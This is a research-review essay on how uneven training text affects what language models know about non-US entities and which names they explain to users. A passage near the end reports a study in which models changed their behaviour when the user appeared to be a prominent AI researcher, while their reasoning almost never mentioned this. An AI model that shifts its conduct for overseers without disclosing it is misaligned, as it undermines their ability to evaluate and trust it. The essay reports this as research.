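Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospitals in Denver and Hanoi are equally well known and that people have written 1,000 English pages about each. Each percentage below is the share of the remaining pages kept at that step.

| Step (invented figures) | Denver: survives | Hanoi: survives | Denver: pages left | Hanoi: pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page is open to everyone | 80% | 64% | 800 | 640 |
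| Crawler reaches it | 50% | 45% | 400 | 288 |
| Site allows the crawler | 85% | 90% | 340 | 259 |
| Passes the English filter | 95% | 80% | 323 | 207 |
| Passes the quality filter | 20% | 18% | 65 | 37 |
| Average copies in the corpus | × 2.0 | × 1.8 | 129 | 67 |

Hanoi ends up with only about half as many pages as Denver, although no single step cuts its pages by more than a fifth relative to Denver's, and blocking works in Hanoi's favour. The removal rates from *AboutMe* can't simply replace the invented ones, because Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, and a page that fails one may be more likely to fail another.

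The example also assumes that people write as much in English about Hanoi's hospital as about Denver's. If 750 of the 1,000 pages about Hanoi's hospital were in Vietnamese, an English-only corpus would contain about 17 pages on it, or 13% of the total for Denver's.

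## Do fewer mentions mean that a model knows less?

Models usually recall less about entities with few mentions in their training text. In a 2026 test of 36 models, far more models recognised American computer scientists than Chinese or Indian ones. But most of the evidence is correlational, and entities with little text also tend to be less famous. Some errors also have causes that more text would not fix.

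### Rare facts and their better-known rivals

Training adjusts a model only a few times for a rare fact, so the model stores it weakly. A similar but more common fact can also override it, which *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls overshadowing. In the paper's example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influences the answer more than "singer" does.

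To measure the effect, they trained models on artificial statements that came in pairs and shared most of their words. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" are an English equivalent. A model that has seen the first phrase far more often may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The training data contained no false statements, so the errors could not come from misinformation. The researchers calculated a relative error rate:

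relative error rate = how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt ÷ how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt

When the ratio of common to rare statements was varied from 2:1 to 100:1, the error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises the error rate by the same amount as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

Even if an entity has a fair number of mentions, the amount of text about it relative to other entities can matter. For example, a model asked about San José in Costa Rica might answer about San Jose in California.

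The researchers set the ratios themselves, so this is good evidence that frequency causes such errors. But the statements were strings of randomly chosen tokens, very unlike web pages. Larger models made more of these errors, whereas Chan and colleagues found that the largest OLMo 2 model was best at overcoming its reliance on mentions. It isn't clear which result applies to today's largest models.

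### The same fact in two directions

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the names of Wikidata entities appear in Dolma, an open corpus built for the OLMo models. About two-thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000.

They then asked about relationships that work in both directions, such as being married or being brothers. If Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul, then Raul has a brother named Diego, but the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model recognised only the first statement. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered "yes" to these questions. In each question, one of the two names had at least 100,000 mentions.

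| Mentions of the other name | Married, common name first | Married, rarer name first | Share a border, common name first | Share a border, rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 71% | 45% | 15% | 14% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 77% | 59% | 41% | 39% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75% | 66% | 51% | 49% |
| Over 100,000 (order arbitrary) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |

For marriages, the order of the names mattered a lot when one spouse was obscure and not at all when both had many mentions. For borders, the order hardly mattered, but the model recognised far more of them when both places had many mentions. He and colleagues suggest that the order matters because frequently mentioned people are usually the subjects of sentences, so the fact mostly appears in the training data with their names first. If so, a model may do worst when a question starts from the obscure person, which is how someone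 who knows that person would probably ask it.

The right answer in this test was always "yes", which is a weakness because a model that answers yes whenever the first name sounds familiar would produce the same pattern without knowing more. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes to 89% of the questions about twin towns in which the common name came first and the other town had under 1,000 mentions, compared with 18% for the much larger OLMo 2 model. Llama probably didn't know so many obscure partnerships. Asking about false partnerships as well would have shown how much of its score came from guessing.

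The paper also compared how often an entity appears in Dolma with how often it appears in Wikidata's statements. On logarithmic scales, the correlation was only 0.29, so either count explains about 8% of the variation in the other. Some entities that *Beyond Questions* classed as least popular, based on their Wikidata statements, may therefore have had plenty of training text.

However, the Dolma counts contain errors, because He and colleagues included ambiguous aliases and dropped names with accents or non-Latin letters. These errors probably lowered the correlation.

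### How a model decides whether to answer

When a model has little information about someone, its answer can either indicate this or contain made-up details. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the outcome depends partly on an internal signal that marks a name as known or unknown.

They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then looked at the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just after it had read the name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this list down into a small number of active features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They scored every feature:

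separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

Across entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, the non-existent film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features also responded more often to songs released after the models were trained, which suggests that these features depend on what was in the training data.

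The researchers then changed the strength of each feature directly by adding a multiple of it to the model's internal state. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature made it decline far fewer questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

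This is strong evidence that the signal affects whether a model answers. It is less direct evidence about the number of mentions, because Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what the model could recall and did not count mentions. The features came from the model before post-training but also controlled the chat version's behavior, so post-training seems to build on a familiarity signal that the model learned from its pretraining text.

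*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a similar mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features switch the refusal off. But a confident answer can still be wrong. The same post reports that Gemma, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

A model may therefore be most likely to invent details about an entity whose name it recognises but which it has learned little about. It is more likely to answer "I don't know" about an entity it has never encountered. This could help explain why GPT-5.4 produced fewer facts about obscure entities in *Beyond Questions* without being much less accurate.

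### Invented links about Hungarian companies

Models can even make more errors about better-known entities. In *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, Varga (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o about 100 Hungarian companies. Half were prominent, such as OTP Bank, and half were small firms with little presence abroad. Every question was in Hungarian and asked for a source, such as a link to the company's data protection policy. A program then tested the 2,062 links and document identifiers in the answers.

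About 53% of the links for prominent companies failed, compared with 38% for small ones. The models also offered links more often for prominent companies. GPT-4o included at least one link in 30% of its answers about prominent companies and in 14% of its answers about small ones.

Varga goes too far in calling every failed link fabricated. About 16% of the failures came from websites that responded but refused access or rejected the request, so some of those pages may exist. A dead link is also different from a false statement about the company, and the program did not check for false statements.

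Companies with an English Wikipedia article had 63% lower odds of a failed link, after adjusting for prominence and for presence in Hungarian Wikipedia and Wikidata. From the overall failure rate of 46%, that would be a drop to about 24%. Having a Hungarian Wikipedia article made no clear difference.

This is only a correlation. Just 16 of the 100 companies had an English article, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better-organised websites. The analysis also treats all 2,062 links as independent, although many concern the same company, so its confidence interval is too narrow. The study didn't compare Hungarian companies with American ones, so it doesn't show that Hungarian companies fare worse.

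### Countries missing from predictions

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues made an early attempt to compare models with a real-world baseline. They gave models the words "I live in" and recorded the probability that each of 127 countries would come next. They then compared each country's probability with its share of all English speakers in the 127 countries.

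GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Canada therefore got about 35 times as much probability per English speaker.

The researchers call a country erased if its share of English speakers is more than three times its predicted probability. This is equivalent to a representation ratio below one-third, with the model's predictions in place of mentions. They then add up the shortfalls of the erased countries:

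erasure = sum, over erased countries, of true share × ln(true share ÷ predicted share)

In an invented example, a country has 6% of the English speakers and a predicted probability of 1%. The ratio is 6, so the country counts as erased and adds 0.06 × ln(6), or about 0.11. A country with 0.1% of the speakers and a probability of 0.01% has a higher ratio, 10, but adds only about 0.002 because it has so few of the speakers. A country with a ratio of 2.9 adds nothing because that ratio is too low to count as erased.

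The threshold of 3 is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it because it gave a total close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They note that a legal or ethical standard could justify a different number, such as the 1.25 implied by a US guideline on hiring discrimination.

The study tested ten models released between 2019 and 2023, using 955 versions of the prompt. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini were erased in all ten models, and 17 other countries were erased in at least one. Model size made little difference.

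The predictions of GPT-NeoX, the largest model tested, mostly reproduced the imbalance in its training corpus, the Pile. Measured against the numbers of English speakers, the model's predictions and the corpus's mentions of countries both had an erasure score of 0.46. The model's score fell to 0.08 when the corpus mentions were the baseline instead.

Schwöbel and colleagues say they have not established the cause experimentally. Tokenization may also contribute, because names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "Uganda" (three pieces), tend to get a lower probability.

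Training the smallest GPT-2 model further to minimise the erasure score reduced erasure. After five passes through the training prompts, erasure was small even for prompts with pronouns absent from those prompts. It fell less for prompts with new verbs, such as "reside". The model also became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising by about 5%.

This remedy changed how likely GPT-2 is to name Pakistan as someone's home, but it didn't teach the model anything about Pakistan. A developer could correct every country's probability this way and still have a model with no information about Lahore's hospitals.

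### Errors in national statistics

*WorldBench* (2024) tested knowledge of countries more directly by asking 20 models from 2023 for statistics such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Moayeri and colleagues measured each error as the difference between the model's figure and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two. An error of 0.5 therefore means that one figure is twice the other.

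| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income countries | 0.346 |
| Low-income countries | 0.480 |

The models did almost as well on Europe as on North America, so the divide is not only between the US and everyone else. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and 13 were European. The 15 with the highest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

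Some of this gap may come from the statistics themselves. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. The same 0.1-tonne miss for a country that emits 8 tonnes gives an error of about 0.01. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest regional gaps. A model that always answered "100%" for access to electricity would also be right about nearly every rich country, even if it had learned nothing about them.

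It is also uncertain whether models make more errors about some countries because they were trained on less text about them. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they left the cause to future work. Errors correlated only weakly with a country's total GDP (−0.19) and population (−0.14), and more strongly with GDP per worker (−0.40). In the audits of image captions, mentions rose with total GDP, so if a lack of mentions were the main cause of errors, total GDP should predict them better than this. However, a few huge economies can distort a correlation based on raw GDP, and a logarithmic scale might give a different result.

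### Which researchers do recent models recognise?

Both of those studies used models that are now at least three years old. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, July 2026) gives better evidence on recent ones. Li and Shi asked 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other entities. For each entity, they gave the model a name and a short description, such as a professor's university and field, and told it to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. The models could not search the web.

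A model counted as recognising an entity only if it gave a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. Saying that a mathematics professor has published papers on equations would not count. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked each answer against a reference text. An entity's score, called its NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses had little effect.

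Computer science professors in the United States scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. This means that about 23 of the 36 models recognised a typical American professor, 12 a Chinese one and 9 an Indian one. Sixteen of the models were Chinese, so American models alone do not explain the gap.

This difference is large, but it isn't between equally prominent researchers. Li and Shi compared professors with similar citation counts and found that models recognised those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at San Diego and Irvine. All four universities are American, so their comparison doesn't show that being in China or India lowers recognition.

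Names may also explain part of the gap, since earlier work by Li found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved recognition. The judge, Gemini, could also add to the gap, because it could credit a fact missing from the reference text only if it could confirm the fact from its own knowledge, which is probably more limited for professors in India. The released data should make it possible to compare professors across countries with equal citation counts.

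When Li and Shi translated the question into Chinese for 240 entities, no group's average score changed by more than 0.04. At least for these entities, asking in Chinese recovered little or none of the missing knowledge.

Two Chinese-language websites scored low on recognition despite being widely used. One tracked available appointments for US visas and had a peak audience of nearly a million people, but scored only 0.39. The other, a site for reviewing university courses, scored 0.14. Programming tools with far smaller audiences scored higher. Li and Shi suggest that users told each other what the sites did without writing much about them by name. These are only two hand-picked cases, but a count of mentions would probably underrate entities like them.

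When asked which of two entities they recognised better, the models tended to pick the one that was more widely known among other models. Their choices had almost no relationship to which one they knew better themselves. Like the Olmo models' popularity judgments, these answers seem to reflect general fame, so researchers can't find a model's gaps simply by asking it.

### Frequent names that models still miss

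More mentions do not always help. For *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected the Arabic and English names of 58,086 Arab and Western entities, including places, foods, first names and sports clubs. They placed these names in passages based on real social media posts and asked models to pick them out. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
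|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

In Arabic, the model was much better at finding Western places than Arab ones, but in English the gap almost disappeared. A shortage of text about Arab places cannot easily explain this, because Arabic text presumably covers them better than English text does.

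The researchers then counted how often each name appeared in a large collection of web text, because the models' own training data are not public. Accuracy was low for some names that appeared fewer than ten times. It was highest for names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, and lower for those that appeared more than a million times.

Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". Even the 70-billion-parameter models found only about 70% of the frequent place names that had another meaning, while most models found close to 90% of those that didn't. Western names rarely have this problem because they are foreign words spelled in Arabic letters, with no other meaning. Names can also be confused with words from other languages that use Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, looks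 like the Persian word for "weight".

Tokenization makes this worse. When a tokenizer has a large Arabic vocabulary, a place name and an everyday word with the same spelling often become the same single token. The models did better on names that the tokenizer split into several tokens.

These results are still consistent with the link between exposure and knowledge. A count of "makloube" includes every use of the word to mean "flipped", so the dish may be mentioned far less often than that. The task also tests whether a model can spot a name in a passage, and a model could fail at that while knowing a good deal about the dish. But Naous and Xu show that adding more Arabic text might not fix every error that looks like a preference for the West.

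### What web search repairs

Many chatbots can now look things up during a conversation, which makes gaps in their memory less important. *WorldBench* tested one model, from the company Cohere, both with and without web search. Search reduced its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

National statistics are an easy case because the World Bank publishes them in the same format for nearly every country. But search can't retrieve information about a clinic in Chad if nobody has put it online.

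Varga also ran a small trial with two companies. Perplexity searches the web, and about 7% of its links failed, compared with 32% to 44% of links from models answering from memory. This is unsurprising because a search tool gets its links from real pages. The check did not establish whether the pages supported the answers.

Search could help with entities covered mostly in a language that the training corpus left out. A model trained mainly on English could find a Hanoi hospital's Vietnamese website and translate its opening hours. But a model that wrongly treats a name as familiar might answer from memory instead of searching. Ferrando and colleagues tested only whether models answered or declined, so it is not yet known whether the same signal affects whether they search.

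Search probably helps least when the user doesn't name a person, place or institution. If a user asks for good places to study hydrology, rather than about a particular university in Nairobi, the model has no name to look up. It may list universities from memory, or word its search in a way that favors famous ones.

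## What do models assume their users know?

A model that can describe harira, a Moroccan soup, in detail may or may not explain what it is when mentioning it to a user. Studies have found that models explain things from some countries more than things from others, but none has shown that the amount of training text is the reason.

### Common ground

Common ground is what the people in a conversation know and assume the others know. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some of it comes from shared experiences and the rest from belonging to the same community. San Franciscans who have never met can mention Noe Valley to each other without adding that it is a neighbourhood.

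People in conversation can check what the other person has understood, but a newspaper reporter has to guess what readers know. A chatbot writing its first answer is in much the same position as the reporter. According to the encyclopedia, the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is the community of English speakers, and membership in it is a poor guide to what any one user knows. Users in Lagos and Nebraska, for example, are familiar with very different names.

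### When do writers explain a name?

In *Reference by Description*, Guha and Gupta (2015) looked at the first mention of each person, place and organisation in 50 articles from five American and two British news outlets, 389 mentions in all. Almost every person came with a description, except for very famous ones such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Countries and large cities usually had none. For smaller places, the journalists added the state and, if necessary, the country.

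Public figures got shorter descriptions than the people in wedding announcements and obituaries. Guha and Gupta attribute this to readers already knowing the public figures. But a writer might also use a description such as "John McCarthy, pioneer in artificial intelligence" to distinguish him from other John McCarthys, even for readers who know the computer scientist well. The number of descriptions is therefore only a rough measure of what writers expect their readers to know.

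Kementchedjhieva, Lu and Tetreault (2020), in *The ApposCorpus*, trained programs to decide whether a name needed an explanatory phrase and, if so, to write one. In one of their examples, a news writer describes Natalie Jaresko as a former finance minister of Ukraine. Most foreign readers need that phrase, but many Ukrainians don't.

The researchers trained the programs on Wikipedia and tested them on news in English, Spanish, German and Polish. About half of the names in the tests had an explanatory phrase. For people in English news, one program matched the writer's decision on whether to include a phrase 72% of the time. In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred another program's phrase about as often as the writer's (47% and 46%). However, they saw each sentence out of context and tended to prefer any explanation to none.

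These programs had no information about who would read the sentence. They learned that writers usually explain who Jaresko is but not who Obama is. A large language model could learn the same pattern from its training text without estimating what its user knows.

### How exposure could mislead a model

Explaining a name makes sense when the risk of confusing the reader outweighs the cost of repeating something the reader already knows. A simple version of this rule is:

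explain the name if k < M ÷ (M + R)

Here k is the probability that the reader knows the name, M is how bad a missing explanation is, and R is how bad a redundant one is. If a missing explanation is four times as bad as a redundant one, the writer should explain any name that the reader has less than an 80% chance of knowing.

The hypothesis is that a model in effect bases k on how often a name appears in its training text. This is plausible because the Olmo models' popularity judgments followed exposure fairly closely. If non-US entities have too little text for their fame, the model would explain them to people who already know them, and it would leave American entities unexplained to people who don't know them. The table gives an example of each error, using the 80% threshold.

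| Reader and name (invented figures) | Readers there who know the name | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, the TV presenter Hebe Camargo | 95% | 30% | Redundant explanation |
| Nairobi, the American football player Tom Brady | 10% | 90% | Missing explanation |

A reader in São Paulo may find the explanation slightly condescending, and a reader in Nairobi learns nothing from being told that a local runner is "the Tom Brady of the marathon".

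Even a perfectly balanced corpus might not prevent the first error. Most people in the world have never heard of Camargo, so a model that accurately estimated her worldwide fame would still explain who she is to a Brazilian unless it took the reader's country into account. Underrepresentation would be easier to see with internationally famous names. If a model explained who a Bollywood star with fans across Asia and Africa was, but didn't do the same for an equally well-known American actor, a shortage of text about the Bollywood star would be a more likely cause.

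### Counting parentheses for 110 countries

The most direct evidence on explanations comes from *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which had models finish sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The study covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics: music, musical instruments, exercise, films and shows, food, clothing, and pictures and statues on the neighbour's front door. GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B each produced 100 completions for every combination of country and topic, 264,000 in total.

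Li and colleagues counted the completions that contained parentheses, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)". They interpret the parentheses as a sign that the model assumes its user comes from outside the culture. These completions were most common for countries in Central Asia, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, and least common for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries.

When the prompts gave no nationality, GPT-4 used no parentheses in 800 completions, while Llama 2 used them 9 times and Mistral 16 times. This is weaker evidence of an American or Western default than it seems, because a model given no nationality may just name something generic, such as pasta or jazz, which nobody would explain.

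They also counted the word "traditional" and mentions of the nationality. At least one of these appeared in nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries. Calling a garment traditional doesn't explain what it is, though the pattern may well be stereotyping.

### Does the count measure assumed familiarity?

The prompt's wording seriously weakens this interpretation. Someone who remarks that a neighbour is Algerian probably isn't Algerian, or at least doesn't live in Algeria, where the remark would be odd, so it is reasonable for the models to explain harira to that person. The study doesn't show what the models would do if an Algerian asked for dinner ideas.

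Two of the models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also had no user in the usual sense. Li and colleagues used the versions from before post-training because the chat versions did not give valid responses. A model at that stage continues a text as a web page might. If English-language food writers usually explain harira and rarely explain lasagne, the model will tend to do the same. The training data would still be the cause, but through how people write about the soup rather than how often they mention it.

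Parentheses are a crude measure as well. The count misses "harira, a rich lentil soup" and includes a film title followed by its year.

The regional pattern only partly fits the exposure hypothesis. Li and colleagues counted the documents mentioning each nationality in RedPajama, an open re-creation of Llama's training data. "Chinese" was among the five most common, which could explain why East Asia had few parentheses. But the five rarest included "Andorran", "Trinbagonian" and "Macanese", and the study places Andorra, Trinidad and Tobago, and Macau in the three regions with the fewest parentheses.

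Those three places may have had many parentheses that their regions' averages hide. Comparing parentheses with mentions for each country would show whether they did. The released completions make this possible, but the paper doesn't report it. It does compare mentions with the number of different foods, songs and so on that a model named for each country. If more text about a country gave a model more to name, the correlation should be positive. It was negative for Llama 2 on all eight topics (−0.09 to −0.30) and positive for Mistral on six of them (up to 0.35), which is little evidence that exposure has an effect.

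All three models are also several generations old. There seems to be no published count of explanations by country for the models of 2026.

### Insiders and outsiders in interview scripts

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, tested a related behaviour on slightly newer models. They had five models write interview scripts between a reporter and local people, using 4,000 prompts divided equally among ten countries. Another model, checked against two human annotators, judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. An insider might ask an American how attitudes to work are changing, while an outsider might ask someone in Pakistan to describe a tradition. The table shows the share of scripts with an outsider's perspective for three of the models and five of the countries.

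| Country | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.5% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| India | 50.9% | 18.9% | 47.7% |
| China | 42.2% | 44.8% | 51.6% |
| Mexico | 57.3% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Papua New Guinea | 72.5% | 86.6% | 79.2% |

The gap between the United States and most of the other countries is very large. Wan and colleagues suggest that one cause is that training data makes the models more familiar with American culture, but they didn't test this. The results for China cast doubt on this as a full explanation. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were presumably trained on plenty of text about China, yet they wrote about it as outsiders around half the time. They may have been imitating English-language journalism, in which a reporter in China is usually writing for readers elsewhere.

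The United States was the only rich English-speaking country among the ten, and none of the ten were in Western Europe. So the study can't show whether the models treat the United States as a special case or would write about Canada and France the same way.

### What readers in three countries found unfamiliar

Neither of those studies checked what real readers know, but *Reading between the Lines* (Saha, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) did. It used 57 English reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States, taken from Goodreads, a book-review website. Fifty readers (8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States) marked anything in the reviews that they found unfamiliar or hard to understand.

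Indian readers often marked references to Al Gore's new film and to Hemingway and the Lost Generation as unfamiliar. American readers marked *3 Idiots*, a hit Hindi film, and "topper", an Indian term for a student with the best marks. A model that treated Al Gore as universally known would have confused some of the Indian readers.

Familiarity also varied a lot within countries. Some Americans didn't recognise Muir Woods, a forest near San Francisco. Indian readers marked something as culture-specific 48% of the times they read a review of an American book, and 34% of the times they read a review of an Indian one. For American readers, the figures were 41% for Indian books and 33% for American ones. These rates are probably higher than for typical reviews, because the researchers used GPT-3.5 to select reviews with at least one unfamiliar cultural item.

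They then told GPT-4o a reader's country and taste in books and asked it to identify cultural references the reader might not understand. About half of the items it picked were ones that readers had marked (precision 0.49), and it found about two-thirds of all the marked items (recall 0.65).

The best evidence against a large disparity is that recall was similar for all three countries. If GPT-4o greatly overestimated how well known American names are, it should have missed many that puzzled Indian readers, and its recall for India should have been lower.

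But eight Indian readers are too few to rule out a moderate difference in recall. Readers from all three countries marked 116 different cultural items. Suppose 40 of these were relevant to Indian readers and 40 to American readers. The margin of error on the difference in recall would then be about 21 percentage points, and larger after accounting for how few readers marked the Indian items. Indians who sign up for paid online studies in English may also know more American names than most Indians do.

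Readers from the same country hardly agreed on which cultural items were unfamiliar, scoring between 0.11 and 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model could predict such varied answers well, and some of the items that counted against GPT-4o's precision would probably have puzzled other readers. The researchers also used GPT-4o to make part of the answer key, by deciding which of the marked passages were cultural.

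A sharper test would use only the American names that Indian readers marked and the Indian names that American readers marked. If GPT-4o missed more of the American names, that would support the hypothesis even if overall recall were similar. Saha and colleagues have released their data, so others could run this test, though the sample would be small.

### Knowing where a user is and acting on it

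GPT-4o had an advantage in that test because the researchers told it the reader's country and asked it to consider what the reader might not know. In an ordinary conversation, a model has to infer the user's country and consider what they might not know without being prompted.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that models are better at working out a user's country than at using that knowledge in their answers. They wrote conversations with users from ten countries, including clues such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or a phone number in a local format. The models, which included Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, then had to either name the user's country or answer a question about a picture, such as how hot something was, in a unit that suited the user.

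With one clue, the best model from each developer identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The models used the right units much less often than they identified the country. Telling them to infer the user's background before answering largely closed this gap, though less so for small models.

A user's country is a better guide to which units they use than to which names they know, because countries have official units, while knowledge of Al Gore varies from person to person. If models often fail to use a user's country when choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, they may well fail to use it when deciding which people to explain. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

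People, too, find it hard to judge a stranger's knowledge from how the stranger talks. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues recorded museum visitors in Washington, D.C., describing sports for 30 to 60 seconds. Some knew a lot about the subject and others very little. Sixty-four American adults and two OpenAI models read transcripts from one expert and one novice, then judged which of the two a third speaker was more like.

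Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 58% of the time, the human participants 54% and GPT-3.5 50%. These models are old and the only topic was sports, but the human score suggests that it is hard to tell what a person knows from a short sample of their speech.

A model could also ask instead of assuming. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, classified messages in logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in only 2% of their turns, a third of the rate for users. Human assistants in another set of dialogues also clarified in 2% of turns, so the comparison with users may make the chatbots look worse than they are.

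The larger difference was that the chatbots said more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Post-training may contribute to models' poor judgment about what users know. An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024), found that training on human preferences made models less likely to check or signal understanding.

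If models generally say too much, they will probably add unnecessary explanations more often than they omit necessary ones, whatever country a name comes from. A high rate of explanations for Kenyan names would therefore be weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself. Testing it requires comparing Kenyan names with American names that are equally familiar to the reader.

### Users whom models recognise by name

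Models can also behave differently based on a user's name alone. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address in the model's context. They asked the same questions under 280 identities, split equally into four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented ordinary Americans.

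When the user seemed to be a well-known person in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5.0 points. Invented people with the same employers had a smaller effect, so the model was responding partly to the names. In a follow-up with 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user.

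In the main experiment, the models' reasoning referred to the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. If a model explained more or less because of a user's name, its reasoning might not show that either.

The study didn't test nationality or count explanations. Its ordinary users were all American, so it can't show whether a model would treat an unknown Moroccan differently from an unknown American. Celebrities had almost no effect on the model's confidence, so fame alone was not enough to change it. The results make it more plausible that a Moroccan name could affect what a model explains, but they are not evidence that it does.

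### An experiment to isolate exposure

To test an existing model, researchers could ask people in Brazil, India, Kenya and the United States which of several hundred names they recognise, and count how often each name appears in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. They would then ask the Olmo model to write pieces that have to include those names, such as a short history of Brazilian television.

The requests would stay the same while the information about the user varied. Miao and colleagues provide a template for this, with conversations that contain no clues, one or two indirect clues, or a direct statement such as "I am from Brazil". Raters who didn't know which version the model had seen would mark every explanation, with or without parentheses. For the conversations in which the user states a country, a regression could then separate the influences on whether the model explains a name:

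log-odds of an explanation = type effect + a·recognition + b·log(1 + mentions) + g·US

Recognition is the share of people in the user's country who know the name, and US is again 1 for American names. If the model's explanations match what users know, a will be clearly negative and b close to zero. If b is also clearly negative, the model explains rarely mentioned names more often than frequently mentioned ones that are equally well known in the user's country. A negative g would mean that the model explains American names less often even after accounting for recognition and mentions.

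A negative b would still not prove that exposure is the cause. Writers probably explain rarely mentioned names more often, so the model could be copying their habits. Errors in the survey could also make b negative, because mentions would then partly stand in for recognition that the survey failed to measure.

Adding invented people to the training data would avoid both problems, since an invented person has no fame outside it. Researchers could invent 800 people and randomly assign each one a nationality (American or Kenyan), a number of differently worded passages (10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000), and a style of introduction (with an explanation of who they are in every passage or in none). Passages in both styles would contain the same facts. This gives 16 combinations with 50 people in each.

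The experiment would need about 2.2 million passages. At 100 tokens each, they would total about 220 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's corpus. The researchers would train the model on these passages, ask it to write about events involving each person, and then count the explanations in its output.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| More mentions lead to fewer explanations, even when the passages follow the same habit | Exposure |
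| The model explains people whose passages explained them | Copying writers' habits |
| Kenyans get more explanations than Americans with the same number and kind of passages | Associations with nationality from earlier training |

More than one of these effects could occur at once, and random assignment would let researchers estimate each one separately. Each level of exposure would include 200 people. If the share of answers that explain who a person is has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the experiment could measure the difference between the rarest and most common names to within about 6 points.

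The researchers should repeat the test after post-training, which could strengthen or weaken any effect. The model may also not have learned enough about people who appear in only ten passages to explain who they are. Giving it a short biography of every person would solve this. The biographies should go in the developer's instructions, because a user who supplied one would already know the person.

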